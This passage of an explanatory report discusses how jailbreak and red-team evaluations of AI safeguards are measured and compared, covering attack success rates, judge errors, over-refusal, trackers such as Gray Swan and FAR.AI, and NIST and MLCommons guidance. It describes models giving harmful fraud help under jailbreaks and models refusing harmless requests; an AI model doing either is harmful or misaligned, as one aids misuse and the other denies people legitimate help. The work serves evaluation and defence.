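| Safeguards | Refusal training plus filters on inputs and outputs; separate results without the filters |
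| Requests | 400 harmful requests, 20 for each of 20 kinds of fraud, with equal weights; 40 public, the rest private; two fraud investigators reviewed them all |
| Attempts | Ten per request, each with a different jailbreak, for 4,000 responses |
| Judge | A language model with a public rubric; TPR about 90%, FPR about 1%, from human labels on this model's responses |
| Harmful help on one attempt | 3.0% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.4%); 11% without the filters |
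| Harmful help within ten attempts | 9% of requests (6% to 13%); 31% without the filters |
| Over-refusal | 6% of 400 similar but harmless requests (4% to 9%); 2% without the filters |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the test and could ask for corrections and security redactions, but could not block publication |

The judge flagged 3.7% of the responses, and the 3.0% in the table is the rate after correcting for the judge's errors.

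Without the threat model, a reader might take 3% as a measure of how hard Heron 2 is to misuse for any purpose. The test covered only fraud by people who give up after ten published tricks, so it doesn't show what a skilled chemist could get from the model. A bank that uses Heron 2 through another company's servers in December might also assume it is buying the system that was tested if the report omits the version and the dates.

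Suppose a rival's developer reports a rate of 5%, measured without filters. Heron 2's rate is 3% with filters but 11% without them, so the rival's model does better when both are measured without filters. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, and finds that most report only one. From Heron 2's two rates, a reader can calculate that its filters stop about 73% of the harmful help that would otherwise get through on a single attempt.

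The list of requests can matter just as much. If 18 of the 36 requests that got harmful help from Heron 2 were about fake invoices, a tester who left out that topic would have reported about 5% within ten attempts instead of 9%. Differences in the number of attempts could also make a better model look worse. A rival that gives harmful help on 5% of requests within ten attempts is doing better than Heron 2, but would look worse beside the 3%.

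The judge's errors have little effect on Heron 2's own result, but they could have a large effect on a comparison if the judge misreads a rival's style. With a false positive rate of 4% on the rival's responses, the judge would flag 6.6% of them even if the rival's true rate were also 3%. Without the interval, readers would probably rank Heron 2 above a model that scored 3.8%, although the test can't distinguish between the two.

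If the next version of Heron 2 halved its harmful responses by refusing a quarter of harmless requests, a report without the over-refusal score would show only the improvement.

Finally, readers need to know who could decide what to publish. Suppose five testers each measured Heron 2 with their own requests, and the developer released only the lowest result. On average that result would be about 2.2%, even if every tester did honest work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes a less drastic form of control, in which outside evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Redacting a working jailbreak is reasonable, but a report should state whether scores were redacted too.

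An entry like this can still contain mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that outsiders often can't repair a flawed comparison unless the tester logged the experiment in great detail. It is therefore worth publishing the verdict on every attempt, with a code number in place of any request that has to stay private. Others could then recalculate the rate for a different number of attempts, or compare two models one request at a time.

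### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Suppose one jailbreak has an attack success rate of 0.65 and another has 0.40. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people who compare such numbers usually want to claim that the first jailbreak would also do better on other requests, and that it is the better attack. They give two conditions that together are enough to justify a comparison.

The first condition, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the two rates estimate) are comparable and the difference between them bears on the claim. Heron 2's one-attempt rate and a rival's ten-attempt rate fail this condition. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

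Results reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to estimate how often attacks work. Stanford's HELM Safety project sends HarmBench requests to models in plain words, so its scores estimate how often a model complies when asked directly. It also uses a different judge. A developer could report either kind of score as its "HarmBench result".

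The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate has to be a sound estimate of its own estimand. The requests must really be harmful, and the judge's verdicts must be close enough to the definition of harm. A judge doesn't have to be perfect for a ranking to be right. If its error rates are the same for models A and B, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_A]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_B]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

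With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both models, a true gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.5 on average, but the safer model would still rank as safer. If the error rates differ between the models, the ranking can reverse.

It is less obvious whether every model should face the same attacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, separates how testers produce responses from how they score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

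The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of safeguards, but the distinction is useful for both. Sending the same 1,000 jailbreaks to two models measures how well each resists that list. Giving the same attacker a week with each model measures how well each resists that attacker, who will probably end up using different prompts on each. Either comparison can be fair, but it would not be fair to compare one model's result on the list with the other's result after the week.

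Even when both conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a medical treatment with a better survival rate may still have worse side effects or cost too much. Similarly, a chatbot with a lower attack success rate may refuse so many harmless questions that a hospital would prefer a different one.

### Comparing the trackers of 2026

Three public trackers rank current models by their safeguards, and each of them measures something different.

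| | Gray Swan | FAR.AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Chance that one jailbreak attempt works | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Weighted mean of refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones |
| Models | 54 in each weapons test | 4, in July 2026 | 56, in December 2026 |
| Includes over-refusal | No | No | Yes |
| Outside ties | Tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Nonprofit; its launch announcement names no funders | 26 industry partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft |

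The safest comparisons are between models within one column of Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker's front page gives no margins of error, but larger gaps take fewer attempts to detect. If attempts were independent, about 290 per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) and Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) on chemical weapons. Detecting the gap between Astra (2.9%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (3.3%) on biological weapons would take about 29,000 per model. Unless they know how many attempts Gray Swan made, readers should treat Astra and Sol as tied on biological weapons.

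Comparing results across categories of harm is riskier. Astra's refusals failed about twice as often for biological weapons as for chemical ones, but the biology requests may have been easier to get answered, or the attacks used with them may have been better. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has neglected biology.

The word "attempt" also has two meanings on Gray Swan's site. In its public contests, an attempt is one message from a participant. The weapons benchmarks include attacks that run over several turns, so there an attempt is presumably a whole attack. GPT-6.1 Terra's break rate of 0.3% in the November contest therefore doesn't show that it is safer than Astra, whose break rate is 1.4%.

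FAR.AI's leaderboard covers earlier models, so it can't directly confirm these rankings, but its results for the same developers are consistent with them. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up far better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is mild evidence that OpenAI has been putting more into these safeguards than Google, though either company could have changed its approach since then.

A low price and a high break rate don't have to go together either, because FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks. A model broken by 3% of attempts, each using a different trick, might have no universal jailbreak. Another might resist almost everything except one trick that works on every request. The second model would probably have a lower break rate, but it would be more dangerous once the trick became public.

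Artificial Analysis ranks models on a composite, so a model can fall in its index by refusing more harmless requests even if its resistance to attack stays the same. The composite may be useful to a buyer who wants a helpful chatbot that also refuses reasonably well, but anyone interested only in misuse needs the refusal rate on its own. Only the open-weight models ran without safety filters, so the separate chart for those models is the fairer comparison for a company choosing among them.

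Each of the three testers has ties to the industry or interests of its own. Gray Swan earns money from companies that it ranks. According to Kahn, it also runs private contests for AI developers whose participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public tracker includes only part of what Gray Swan knows. The tracker includes results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Cygnet is the company's own product, as the label suggests, Gray Swan is grading its own work alongside other companies'. It does publish an independence policy, a list of changes and a way to report errors.

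NVIDIA and Microsoft, both model developers, helped develop the list of risks that Artificial Analysis launched with its index. Industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and one of them is Gray Swan, so the two trackers are not entirely separate sources. FAR.AI describes itself as independent, but it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards, and alarming results strengthen the case for such a standard. There is no sign that any of these interests changed a score. The best protection against bias would be for testers with different interests to test the same models in the same month, which would also show how far their rankings agree.

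### Attempts at a common practice

HELM Safety was an early attempt to give every model the same tests. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched it in 2024, they cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. Kaiyom and colleagues also looked for published results for 24 prominent models on the five benchmarks they had chosen. Only 17 of the 120 possible results had been published in full for the current version of the model. Sixteen models had none, and no model had more than three.

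HELM Safety filled in those gaps and has since grown to cover 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. But the lab marks both XSTest and HELM's version of HarmBench as saturated.

The lab's analysis shows one effect of saturation. It gives each model a score θ and each request a difficulty *z*, and assumes that the chance of a correct response is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

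This puts models on a common scale while allowing for some requests being harder than others. But one of the 81 models got the same verdict on all 400 requests, so no finite score fits it. If that verdict was "safe", getting a finite score would require testing the model on harder requests.

MLCommons' AILuminate grades each system against a reference made up of accessible models. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that the system appears to present no more risk than the reference within the hazards tested, not that it is free of risk.

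A relative grade is easier for a buyer to understand than a percentage, but it depends on the reference. Suppose a grade required at most half as many violations as the reference. A chatbot that broke the rules in 1.9% of its responses would earn the grade if the reference's rate was 4%, but not if a newer reference's rate was 3%. Reports should always give the benchmark version with the grade, and preferably the violation rate too. MLCommons itself warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the judge's errors and variation in a system's responses.

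For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons reports a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable responses to ordinary requests minus the share under attack, with the same judges scoring both. The gap shows how much attacks weaken a system, but by itself it is a poor way to rank systems. A system that falls from 99% to 85% has a gap of 14 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5, even though it does much worse both with and without an attack.

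The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods, and demonstrates them on the results of 22 leading language models on three tests of ability.

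The guidance is voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft mainly addresses what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to robustness. Public comments closed on March 31, and the international network's guidance, published in July, still linked to the initial draft. The network's guidance draws on NIST's and adds that testers should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes refusal testing, red teaming and how to interpret results.

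A tester of safeguards can use the statistics in these documents, but they don't provide a finished standard for threat models, attempts or over-refusal. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) uses a new name for the NIST centre behind AI 800-2, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 24 the centre asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, which an attack success rate does not measure.

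### Do better scores mean safer models?

Safety scores often rise from one generation of models to the next, and so does general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on general tests, then calculated how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. Many of the correlations were high. The researchers worried that developers could present ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing. They wanted safety research to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

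Resistance to misuse seems to be one of those properties. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. FAR.AI's four models were all among the most capable of their time, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. A company is therefore unlikely to get strong safeguards just by building a more capable model, and a large lead on tests of this resistance probably reflects work on safety.

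A model's ability can still affect its refusal scores in either direction. A weak model may fail to understand a disguised request and get credit for safety, as Llama 3.1 8B could have for its garbled replies in African languages. A stronger model may work out what is being asked and then either refuse or help. On harmless requests, better comprehension should mostly reduce mistaken refusals, because a model that knows what a Python process is has no reason to refuse to explain how to kill one.

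An improvement that comes from general ability is still real, which is a good reply to the safetywashing argument. A pharmacist who gets fewer needless refusals benefits whatever the cause. The cause matters when a developer credits the improvement to a particular safety method. The evidence for that claim is a comparison between two models that differ only in the method, such as the two smaller models OpenAI trained to test safe completions. A correlation across many companies' models can't show whether the method caused the improvement, because a rich company may spend heavily on both ability and safeguards.

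A falling attack success rate can also hide a growing danger. If *h* is the average harm that a successful attack makes possible, then

$$\text{expected harm per attempt}=\mathrm{ASR}\times h$$

Suppose a new model gives harmful answers in 2% of attempts, down from 4% for the previous model, but those answers are three times as useful to an attacker. The expected harm per attempt rises by half, so the new model is more dangerous even though its safeguards have improved.

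Testers can make these changes easier to see by reporting a model's ability alongside its safety results. Artificial Analysis plots its index and the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence, so readers can pick out models that refuse more or less than others of similar ability. For dangerous subjects, a measure of ability in the same domain, taken with the safeguards off, would be more useful. A 2% success rate in biology is a minor problem if the model can provide only textbook information, but it could justify stopping a release if the model can guide a novice through laboratory work.
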